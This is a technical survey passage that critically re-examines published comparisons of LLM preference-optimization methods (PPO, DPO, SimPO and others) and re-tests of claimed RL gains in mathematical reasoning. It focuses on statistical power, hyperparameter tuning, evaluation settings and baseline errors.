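Researchers can find out which loss produces the better model in a real training run by holding the starting model, data and code fixed and changing only the method. Several teams have done this for preference optimization, one of them with more than 3,500 training runs, and their rankings conflict. Much of the conflict comes from the effort spent tuning each method and the precision of the measurements, neither of which a controlled design takes care of by itself.

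### PPO against DPO

By early 2024, DPO models led many academic benchmarks, while products such as ChatGPT relied on PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University, compared the two methods by training models with each for dialogue, safety and programming. On a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, GPT-4 preferred the PPO version of Llama-2-7B in 42% of comparisons and the DPO version in 30%, and the rest were ties. The gap was far wider on CodeContests, a collection of competition programming problems, where a 34B model solved 15.2% after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code.

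The PPO scores depended heavily on details of the implementation. The same team built PPO up step by step on APPS, another set of programming problems, again with a 34B model:

| Training | Introductory problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% |
| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 18.0% |
| ... plus advantages rescaled within each batch | 38.1% |
| ... plus a larger batch | 42.3% |
| ... plus a reference model that slowly follows the trained one | 44.4% |

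If Xu and colleagues had stopped at their first version of PPO, they would have reported that PPO halves a model's score, and an iterative form of DPO, which reached 34.2%, would have looked far better. The full version of PPO did better relative to SFT as model size increased, scoring slightly below it at 7B, 2.7 points above it at 13B and 5.8 points above it at 34B.

Hamish Ivison and colleagues at Ai2 compared the two methods again in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). According to *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), Ivison's team found that PPO did slightly better than DPO on several benchmarks, and that larger reward models and synthetic preference data also helped. Spangher and colleagues' own results put DPO ahead of PPO.

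### Eight losses with a search for each

The most careful comparison of DPO variants comes from a company, T-Tech. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, used the usual academic recipe of SFT on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback. For each of eight losses they tried at least six values of $\beta$, most of them with several learning rates. The project took about 651 GPU-days.

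ORPO originally combined SFT and preference training in a single stage. That version reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3.1-8B. To make the methods comparable, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT first and then applied only ORPO's preference term. ORPO then reached 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. A reader who saw only the single-stage result would have attributed the roughly nine-point gap with DPO to ORPO's loss, when it came from the training setup.

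Once tuned, the eight methods divided into two groups. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning their losses depend on the gap between the two answers' scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise, meaning they push the winner's score up and the loser's down separately, even when the gap is already wide. On Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.6% after SFT, 13.5% to 17.3% after the pointwise methods and 19.0% to 21.5% after the pairwise ones, with margins of error of about two points. Of the 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, the actual split was the most extreme, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. With a 3B model, the two groups' scores overlapped.

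The mathematics results need no LLM judge, since a program can check the answers. Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.2% after SFT and between 28.4% and 30.2% after the eight preference methods. Qwen2.5-14B scored 24.0% after SFT and between 30.8% and 32.8% after the preference methods. Preference training raised scores by six to nine points, while the eight methods differed by at most two points at each model size. The pairwise methods clearly outperformed the pointwise ones only at 14B.

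Gorbatovski and colleagues offer an explanation for the advantage of pairwise losses over pointwise ones. A model may give high scores to every answer to one prompt and low scores to every answer to another. This offset doesn't affect which answer to a prompt is better, but pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to remove it. In a toy network with an artificial offset, pointwise methods fell behind at intermediate sizes and caught up once the network was large enough for the task. If the same is true of language models, the advantage of pairwise losses should also fade when the training data is easy for the model.

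A weakness of the study is that its authors chose each method's settings using the same benchmark scores they reported. This inflates every method's results, especially for methods with more settings to choose from. On Mistral-7B, for example, they tried 11 values of $\beta$ for ORPO and six for DPO. They also checked that the pairwise advantage at 8B holds when the scores from each method's three best settings are averaged.

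Their Mistral-7B results also show how much a published baseline can understate a rival method's performance. Meng and colleagues reported a length-controlled win rate of 11.8% for IPO on this model, below DPO and far below their own method, SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same base model, the same two datasets and the same benchmark, and started from a slightly weaker SFT model, but their IPO run reached 24.5%, the best of the eight methods they tested. Tuning may not account for all of this 12.7-point increase, since the pipelines differ in other ways, but the increase is about twice the 6.4-point lead that Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO over DPO.

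### Seventeen algorithms and a judge that is right 70% of the time

Spangher and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google Research, covered far more methods. They ran 17 algorithms by their own count, including PPO, GRPO, DPO and older reinforcement learning methods, in more than 3,500 training runs. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to summarize Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless answers. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings, which they chose after consulting the methods' creators.

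To compare the winners of these searches, they had a larger Gemma model judge each one against the SFT model on 200 prompts. They put the judge's accuracy at 70%. If $w$ is the true win rate, $a$ is the judge's accuracy, and errors are equally likely in both directions, the observed win rate is

$$w_{\mathrm{obs}} = a\,w + (1-a)(1-w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tfrac12 = (2a-1)\left(w-\tfrac12\right)$$

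If a judge picks the better response 70% of the time, a method with a true win rate of 60% has an expected measured win rate of $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.4=0.54$. The judge's errors shrink every distance from 50% to four tenths of its true size. On 200 prompts the standard error is 3.5 points, so the method's measured win rate averages only about one standard error above 50%.

Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts because a power calculation gave them an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. That figure is right for an observed win rate of 60%, but with this judge, the true win rate would have to be 75% to produce an observed rate that high. If the true rate is 60%, 200 prompts give only about a 20% chance of a significant result, and an 80% chance would require about 1,200 prompts.

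The scores also suggest that the judge's errors were not symmetric. A symmetric judge with 70% accuracy would give even a perfect model 70% on average, yet GRPO scored 75% on summaries. The five-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be chance. The judge may also be more accurate when one answer is much better, or it may favor the same kinds of answers as the Gemma reward model used to train the competitors. Spangher and colleagues warn that their reward models sometimes gave high rewards to collapsed models, and they print a "summary" that repeats the fragment "increa" over and over.

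Some of the ranking is still believable. DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline (a simple algorithm that compares each reward with an expected value) won at least 62% of comparisons on both tasks, with either of two reward models as the judge. Spangher and colleagues also list IPO among the consistent top performers, but it won 69% of comparisons on summaries and only 51% on helpful and harmless answers with the larger judge. Differences of a few percentage points among the best methods mean little.

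With that judge, DPO won 69% on both tasks and PPO 58% and 59%. The gap on each task is a little over two standard errors, so noise alone probably doesn't explain why this result reverses Xu and colleagues'. But the two teams compared different things. Spangher and colleagues used an online form of DPO that collects new preferences during training. For PPO, they searched over the learning rate, penalty weight and sampling temperature, but not over any of the three changes that had improved PPO's results in Xu and colleagues' experiments. DPO might also have done better with a lower learning rate, because the lowest one they tried worked best on every task.

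### A ranking that reversed between 1.5B and 7B

These studies don't show whether a ranking of methods on small models holds for larger ones. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, addressed this with OXRL, a software framework in which every algorithm uses the same data pipeline, training code and evaluation. Li trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and evaluated them on its 1,319 test problems. The study took about 240 training runs and cost roughly $700 in total.

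| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO (token-level) | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

Among the five methods that Li ran at both 1.5B and 7B parameters, SimPO ranked last at the smaller size and first at the larger, while SFT fell from first to last. Li calls this a complete inversion of the ranking, but IPO ranked above KTO at both sizes.

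Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so LoRA could have caused the reversal. To check, Li trained 3B models both ways. SFT scored 18.4% with full fine-tuning and 18.0% with LoRA, DPO scored 14.4% and 16.0%, and SimPO scored 6.9% both times. LoRA made little difference at 3B, and Li concludes that model size drove the reversal. But full fine-tuning at 7B did not fit on the hardware, so this conclusion depends on the untested assumption that LoRA also makes little difference at 7B.

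Li also tested the trained models on other tasks. At 1.5B parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. On three tests of general reasoning, the gap was 0.47 points. Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training.

A simpler reading is that training had almost no effect elsewhere. The starting model averaged 59.3% on the general tests, and every trained model scored within 0.3 points of that, which left little room for the methods to differ. Li also reports that the ranking inverted on MATH, with SimPO rising to second place. The standard error of a score near 27% on 5,000 problems is about 0.6 points, so the whole ranking there could be noise.

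### What five seeds can detect

The part of Li's study most relevant to academic papers compares the DPO loss with 19 variants at 1.5B, using five seeds for each. Because each of the 19 tests could produce a false positive, Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19 to give 0.0026. No variant beat DPO at that threshold. Only SimPO differed significantly, and it was 11.5 points worse. Li concludes that changing the loss is worth about one point and advises practitioners to use ordinary DPO.

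How large an improvement could this design have found? DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If a variant's scores vary as much, the standard error of the difference between two averages of five runs is

$$\mathrm{SE} = 2.27\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.44 \text{ points}$$

With so few runs, a t-test at the corrected threshold requires an observed lead of about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points. A variant whose true lead was exactly that large would pass only about half the time. To pass 80% of the time, it would need a true lead of about 5.4 standard errors:

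$$\Delta_{\min} \approx 5.4 \times 1.44 \approx 7.8 \text{ points}$$

Li's paper claims 80% power to detect a one-point difference, but the actual power is below 1%. The claim is also internally inconsistent, because it equates one point with 0.8 standard deviations, which would be 1.8 points here.

Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that there is none. ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.9 before the correction. KTO's lead of 0.7 points has an interval from about −2.5 to 3.9. To show that two methods are equivalent, a researcher has to name a margin too small to matter, such as one point, and show that the whole interval lies inside it. None of Li's variants could have passed at that margin, because the standard error of DPO's average alone is one point. The 20 results are compatible with every variant being as good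 as DPO, but also with several being better by more than most papers claim.

### Seeds, answer formats and one wrong setting

Even the standard deviation of 2.27 is doubtful. After the first experiments, Li discovered that the framework had not passed the seed to the component that shuffles the training data, so runs with different seeds trained on the same examples in the same order and produced identical models. Li deserves credit for reporting the bug, fixing it, and repeating the main experiments at 1.5B and some of those at 3B.

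The comparison of 20 losses is harder to interpret. Li reports that 12 of them ended with identical loss values in all five runs, apparently because of the same fault. Identical models should get the same test score, or very nearly, because Li's evaluation always picks the most probable next token. Yet every method in the results shows a spread of at least 0.6 points, which Li does not explain. If DPO's real variation is closer to the 0.6 points that Li found in three repaired runs, the smallest detectable difference drops to about two points, still twice the claimed figure.

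The repeated runs also show that a single run can be misleading. SimPO originally scored 43.4% at 1.5B but averaged 38.7% over three repaired runs. At 3B, two repaired DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li did not repeat the 7B experiments, so each 7B result amounts to one run, even where Li used two seeds. At that size, SimPO leads DPO by two points, or 26 problems. Sampling error on 1,319 problems could produce a gap that large even without variation between runs.

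The 3B results have a different problem. The experiment was meant to separate the effect of model size from that of LoRA, but it mostly measured formatting. Li's main score counts an answer only if it appears in the required format. The starting model's score fell from 31.2% at 1.5B to 10.7% at 3B, even though the larger model was not worse at arithmetic. Under a more flexible rule that looks for the number in free text, the 3B starting model scored 62.9%, and all three methods Li checked lowered that score: SFT to 44.3%, DPO to 42.9% and SimPO to 40.6%.

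The scoring rule also decides who wins at 7B:

| Method at 7B | Required format | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

Under the flexible rule, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth, less than a point above SFT. Li interprets SimPO's higher score under the strict rule as unusually good formatting. Alternatively, the model may give the correct answer and then keep writing, in which case a flexible rule that takes the last number in the text would pick up the wrong one. Either way, SimPO's rise from last to first depends on the choice of rule.

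SimPO's poor results on the smaller models have a likely cause as well. Li states that each variant used its published default settings, but SimPO ran with $\beta=0.1$ and a margin $\gamma=0.5$. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5, at least 20 times higher. A separate tuning study, *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), recommends 1.0 to 1.5. The SimPO loss for one pair is

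$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta-\gamma), \qquad \Delta = s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The model reaches the margin when $\Delta=\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, that is 0.25, so the preferred answer's tokens have to be about 1.3 times as probable, on (geometric) average, as those of the rejected one. With Li's settings it is 5, and they have to be about 150 times as probable.

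Training can hardly reach such a target, so it keeps pushing the two responses in each pair further apart. A pair's influence is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Delta)$. As $\Delta$ grows from 0 to 1, this factor falls from 0.62 to 0.18 with $\beta=2$, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 with $\beta=0.1$. With the smaller $\beta$, pairs that the model has already learned therefore keep almost all of their influence. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing SimPO's gradients. It finds that $\beta$ sets both the size of the updates and how strongly the loss discounts well-separated pairs, which makes the results very sensitive to it.

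The one significant result in Li's comparison of 20 losses is therefore a finding about SimPO with an unsuitable setting. The closest available check on the reversal itself is Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics experiments, which also used Qwen2.5 models. After a serious search of settings for both methods, they chose $\beta=20$ for SimPO, 200 times Li's value. SimPO still did not overtake DPO at either size, scoring 78.9% on GSM8K against DPO's 83.0% at 7B, and 85.9% against 87.3% at 14B. This is not an exact repetition, because their starting models, preference pairs and sampling differed from Li's. SimPO might also do better with a higher $\beta$, since 20 was the highest value they tried.

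### Random selection as a baseline

Academic papers also propose better ways to choose training data. In online DPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt during training, and a judge labels some of the pairs of answers. Active selection tries to reduce the number of labels needed by picking the most informative pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method with picking pairs at random, using the same labeling budget and three seeds. The method picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward.

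Random selection usually did as well or better. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B trained with random selection won 54.7% of comparisons with the SFT model. With active selection it won 49.0%, no better than skipping preference training. The standard deviations were below one percentage point, and using two smaller GPT-5 models as judges gave the same ranking. Active selection also made each round of labeling and training take 20 times as long.

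Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may still protect fragile models from collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the open reward models, it lost an average of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks under random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9, and nothing under active selection. The random-selection figures would fit two runs that lost almost nothing and a third that lost about 28 points. With Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback and a weak reward model, however, active selection lost 9.4 points on average and random selection gained 1.1. Three seeds are too few to say which method collapses more often. Win rates can also hide a collapse. In one Gemma-2B run, the model ended up returning only empty answers, but its win rate according to the reward model rose above 70%.

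The study tested one form of active selection on models of up to 7B parameters, so other forms may still work. It does show that a paper on data selection needs a random baseline with the same budget.

### What survives across the studies

The best-supported result is that choosing among well-tuned pairwise losses matters much less than doing preference training at all. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B experiments, DPO raised the SFT model's Arena-Hard score by 16 points, and the best other loss scored 2.5 points higher than DPO. Li's comparison is consistent with this but adds little support, because it could have detected only very large gains. The result is limited to fixed preference pairs and models up to 14B.

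No ranking of the pairwise losses has held up. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests, SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but the lowest average of the four in mathematics. ORPO and KTO averaged slightly higher than DPO in Li's comparison at 1.5B. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) also trained on GSM8K in *PORT*, using the 11B model Falcon2, and found DPO ahead of both. A reported lead of three or four points for a new loss is therefore convincing only if the researchers tuned DPO as thoroughly as their own method.

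Decisions about the rest of the recipe had larger effects. Running SFT first raised ORPO's score by nine points. Training on the model's own fresh answers may matter as much. In Li's repaired runs at 1.5B, GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, far more than the variation between seeds, and the online form of DPO did about as well as GRPO on one of Spangher and colleagues' two tasks. These results are consistent with Song and colleagues' argument about coverage. But fresh answers were not enough in Xu and colleagues' APPS experiments, where iterative DPO scored below SFT at 7B, 13B and 34B even though test programs labeled the answers almost perfectly.

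Whether PPO beats DPO remains open, because no study here gave both methods a full search and fresh data. Besides Li's reversal, other results suggest that rankings depend on model size. PPO's advantage over SFT in programming appeared only above 7B. The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses appeared at 8B but not at 3B in one setting, and at 14B but not at 7B in another. These results don't provide a rule for predicting the ranking in a much larger model.

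At academic scale, researchers can afford the missing precision. Detecting a one-point gain among Li's 20 losses with 80% power would take about 155 seeds per method, or 3,100 runs in total, assuming the same spread and corrected threshold. At Li's average of 0.3 GPU-hours per run and $3 per GPU-hour, the training would cost about $2,800.

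## Re-testing published gains in mathematical reasoning

Tests of mathematical reasoning need no LLM judge, and many teams release the weights of the models they train. Anyone with a suitable GPU can re-test both a released model and the model it was trained from to see whether they get the published gain.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues at the universities of Tübingen and Cambridge re-tested more than 20 released models. The original papers had used different software, token limits and temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token), and some had sampled one answer per question while others sampled 64. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model with the same software on the same type of rented GPU. They tuned the temperature for each model, used the prompt format it expected, and allowed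 answers of up to 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for models that build on Qwen2.5-Math.

They ran the three smallest tests ten times per model and the three larger tests three times, with a different seed each time. These evaluation seeds change which answers a model happens to write but don't change its weights.

### What 30 questions can measure

The best known of the small tests, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), has 30 questions a year, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points to a score. Hochlehnert and colleagues scored nine models with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across their tests. The 15-point figure cannot be a standard deviation, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent answers can't exceed about 9 points. It is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

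Averaging over seeds removes only part of the error. Suppose a model solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $\bar S$ is its average score over $K$ runs on $n$ questions. If the questions are a random draw from all the questions the exam might have contained, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar S) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]}{nK}$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the sampling of answers. Only the second contains $K$.

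DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. The total variance of a single run's score is about $\bar p(1-\bar p)/n$, where $\bar p$ is the average score and $n$ is the number of questions, which gives a standard error of 8.3 points. Subtracting the variance between seeds from the total leaves the variance due to the choice of questions.

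| Runs averaged | Error from sampling answers | Error from the choice of questions | Combined standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 6.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 64 | 0.6 points | 6.7 points | 6.7 points |

Even after 64 runs, the 95% margin of error on this model's ability at AIME-style problems is about 13 points either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

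Two models that answer the same 30 questions share some of this error, since a hard exam lowers both scores. How much of it cancels depends on how the gain is spread across questions. If training adds 8.3 points on every question, the choice of questions has no effect on the measured gain. If it adds 50 points on five questions and nothing on the other 25, the average gain is again 8.3 points, but a different exam might contain two such questions or eight. The choice of questions then gives the gain a standard error of about 3.4 points, which running more seeds cannot reduce. Ten seeds can therefore establish that one model beats another on AIME 2024, but showing that it is better at competition mathematics requires more questions.

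Small tests also distort averages across benchmarks. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) proposes a change to GRPO and reports that it raises a 3B Llama model's average over four tests by 3.1 points. That average weights the four tests equally, although one has 500 questions and the other three have 100 in total. If every question counted equally, the gain would be about 1.7 points.

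### Which gains held up

The table gives average scores from Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-test for some of the models trained with reinforcement learning, each under its starting model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B** | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% | 52.4% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% | 53.2% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% | 84.1% | 53.7% |
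| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% | 51.8% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% | 56.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% | 55.5% |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% | 29.0% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% | 39.3% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% | 43.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 30.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% | 47.6% |

The Open-RS team reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, including AIME. In the re-test, the three Open-RS models scored 0.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points higher than their starting model on AIME 2024. With ten seeds per model, the standard error of each difference is between 2 and 3 points, so none of these gains is distinguishable from sampling noise.

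DeepScaleR started from the same model, and its gain held up on re-testing. It scored 8.3 points higher than that model on AIME 2024, a difference of about 3.2 standard errors, and 8.0 points higher on AIME 2025. In a separate analysis in the same paper, the AIME 2025 gain was only 4.4 points, so the size of that gain is less certain than its direction. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, DeepScaleR gained only half a point.

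Hochlehnert and colleagues are sometimes too strict. They argue that the recent gains on AIME 2024 mean little because they fall within the range of the starting model's single runs. But a trained model's average can fall within that range and still be clearly higher than the starting model's average. Single runs of the starting model have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, while its ten-run average has a standard error of only 1.5.

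They also distinguish DeepScaleR from FastCuRL more sharply than the scores support, treating the first as the one robust improvement in its group and the second as a case of overfitting to AIME 2024. FastCuRL gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025, about 2.3 standard errors, and finished slightly ahead of DeepScaleR on OlympiadBench. It trailed DeepScaleR on AIME 2025 by less than two standard errors.

Reinforcement learning brought much larger gains to base models that had no prior post-training. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 12 and 15 points on MATH-500, where the standard deviation between seeds was about half a point. Their gains on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025. Oat-Zero's gain fell from 7.3 points to 0.1, and LIMR went from a gain of 10.0 points to a loss of 0.9.

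Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this gap to overfitting during reinforcement learning. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 12 points lower on the newer exam even before any reinforcement learning, so that training did not cause all of it. The 2025 questions may be harder for these models, or Qwen's pretraining data may contain the older ones. The gain did not always vanish. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from a model that solved no AIME 2025 problems and reached 15.7%. It also beat Qwen's instruction-tuned 7B model on five of the six tests.

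SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model produced the most consistent improvements. OpenThinker-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, scored about 18 points higher than Qwen's instruction-tuned model on AIME 2024 and 19 points higher on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT generalizes better than current reinforcement learning. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method, because the SFT models were trained on solutions from a far more capable model, while a model in reinforcement learning has to find solutions itself.

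Some of the gains from reinforcement learning also shrink when a model gets several attempts. With one attempt per question, DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points on AIME 2024 in the separate analysis. On pass@10, the share of questions for which at least one of ten attempts is correct, it led by 0.2 points. The most likely explanation is that training made the model more reliable on questions the starting model could already solve occasionally. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of variety in the models' answers, and state that pass@k fell only where single-attempt accuracy also fell. But II-Thought, which was trained from the same starting model, gained 2.5 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt and lost 3.6 with ten.

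### Temperature, machines and software

In Hochlehnert and colleagues' experiments, changing the temperature alone moved a model's score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens from sampling, moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better scores but more variation. A low token limit hurts models that reason at length by cutting them off before they state an answer. Instruction-tuned models do worse without the chat format they learned in training.

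Evaluation settings can reverse a result. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, describes a 14B model that beat its starting model by 16.7 points when both always chose the most probable next token. With the models' long "thinking" mode switched on, the 14B model lost to its starting model by 23.6 points.

The computer used for testing can also affect a model's score. Different processors and libraries round numbers differently, and a tiny change in probability can lead the model to choose a different token, after which the rest of the solution may diverge. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same models on five computing clusters and found that AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and up to 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B.

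It is less clear how much of that comes from the hardware. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, and five identical machines each do ten runs, the gap between the highest and lowest machine averages will typically be about 4.4 points by chance. So the 6-point difference is unremarkable, and the 8-point one is only moderately surprising. The effect of the evaluation software is also uncertain. S1.1-7B scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 under one evaluation program and 17.7% under another, but each figure averages only three runs.

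*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports six evaluations of one model on AIME 2025, with scores ranging from 20.4% to 23.3%. The scores are consistent with averages over 16 answers per question. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, six such averages should span about 3 points, which is close to the observed range. A paper could therefore report a 2-point gain on this test solely because of which evaluation its authors happened to keep.

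### How a low baseline creates a gain

A gain is the difference between two scores, so it looks larger if the starting model's score is too low. In a 2025 online post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared the starting model's score in each paper with scores for the same model from its developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, or from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers' starting scores were far too low, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly evaluated. Prabhu is also an author of Hochlehnert and colleagues' critique, so the two critiques are not independent.

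Chandak and colleagues suspect that starting models scored too low because of unsuitable temperatures, short token limits, missing examples in the prompt, and programs that failed to find correct answers in the model's text. The last problem, which also lowered the score of Li's 3B starting model, is especially misleading. Reinforcement learning rewards only recognized answers, so a model soon learns the expected format, and its score jumps even if it is no better at mathematics.

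One of their cases is *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards. The paper's baseline was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model.

| Reward in training | Score after training | Gain over 49% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | about 78% | 28.8 points | about 14 points |
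| Random | about 70% | 21.4 points | about 6 points |

Using the higher baseline halves the gain from correct rewards and cuts the gain from random rewards by about 70%. Random rewards therefore produce less than half the gain of correct rewards, down from three quarters with the low baseline.

This subtraction mixes two evaluation protocols, so a more careful evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too and left the original gains intact. The re-test offers some evidence against that. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other models trained with reinforcement learning from the same Qwen model, and all three scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500. The 78% in *Spurious Rewards* is in that range, so its evaluation seems to have lowered mainly the untrained model's score. Settling the question would require scoring both models under one protocol, which is why Chandak and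 colleagues ask teams to release their weights and the model's answer to every question.

Sometimes the flaw is in how researchers trained the baseline, which re-scoring cannot reveal. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines methods that combine imitation of example solutions and reinforcement learning in a single stage. Earlier papers had reported that these methods outperformed the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

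Much of the single-stage methods' advantage came from a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch of examples is too large for memory, the library splits it into small pieces and adds up their contributions before updating the model. In one configuration, DeepSpeed silently dropped some of the pieces, which weakened the SFT stage of the baseline. Fixing this bug closed most of the gap. With the corrected baseline, the usual sequence beat all five single-stage methods on tests close to the training data, for both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This invalidates the published comparisons, but a single-stage method might still improve on properly done SFT when added to it. The bug also affected other popular training packages, so it may have distorted results well beyond these papers.

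### How much training runs differ

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested one set of trained weights per method. Their results over ten evaluation seeds show that DeepScaleR's released model is better than its starting model, but not whether the DeepScaleR method would succeed again with a different training seed. Two studies from 2026 trained models of over 30 billion parameters several times and came to very different conclusions about how much the training seed matters.

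In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) of Sophea AI, a company in Athens, used SFT with LoRA to fine-tune a 35B Qwen model to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than other differences they had been interpreting, including those between data selections and between training schedules. The only effect on accuracy that remained supported was a 6.9-point difference, which they had estimated from 15 separately trained models.

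In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) saw almost no such variation. Their team, mainly at Meta, trained a 32B model on programming problems with reinforcement learning and repeated three configurations with three seeds each. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the standard deviation between runs was at most about half a point. For a 7B model, it was 0.7 to 1.0 points.

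Smaller studies with repeated training runs are closer to Zheng and colleagues' results. *PRIOR* (2026) reports three GRPO runs of a 7B vision-language model from each of two starting points. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two runs differed by 4.0 points on one benchmark and by at most 2.1 points on the others.

| Study | Training | Test | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
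| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT with LoRA, 35B | Greek reasoning | 4.4 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 32B | LiveCodeBench | 0.2 to 0.5 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 7B | LiveCodeBench | 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| *PRIOR* | GRPO, 7B | Five visual benchmarks, pooled | 0.2 and 1.1 points |
| *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* | GRPO, 7B | MATH-500 | 0.8 points |

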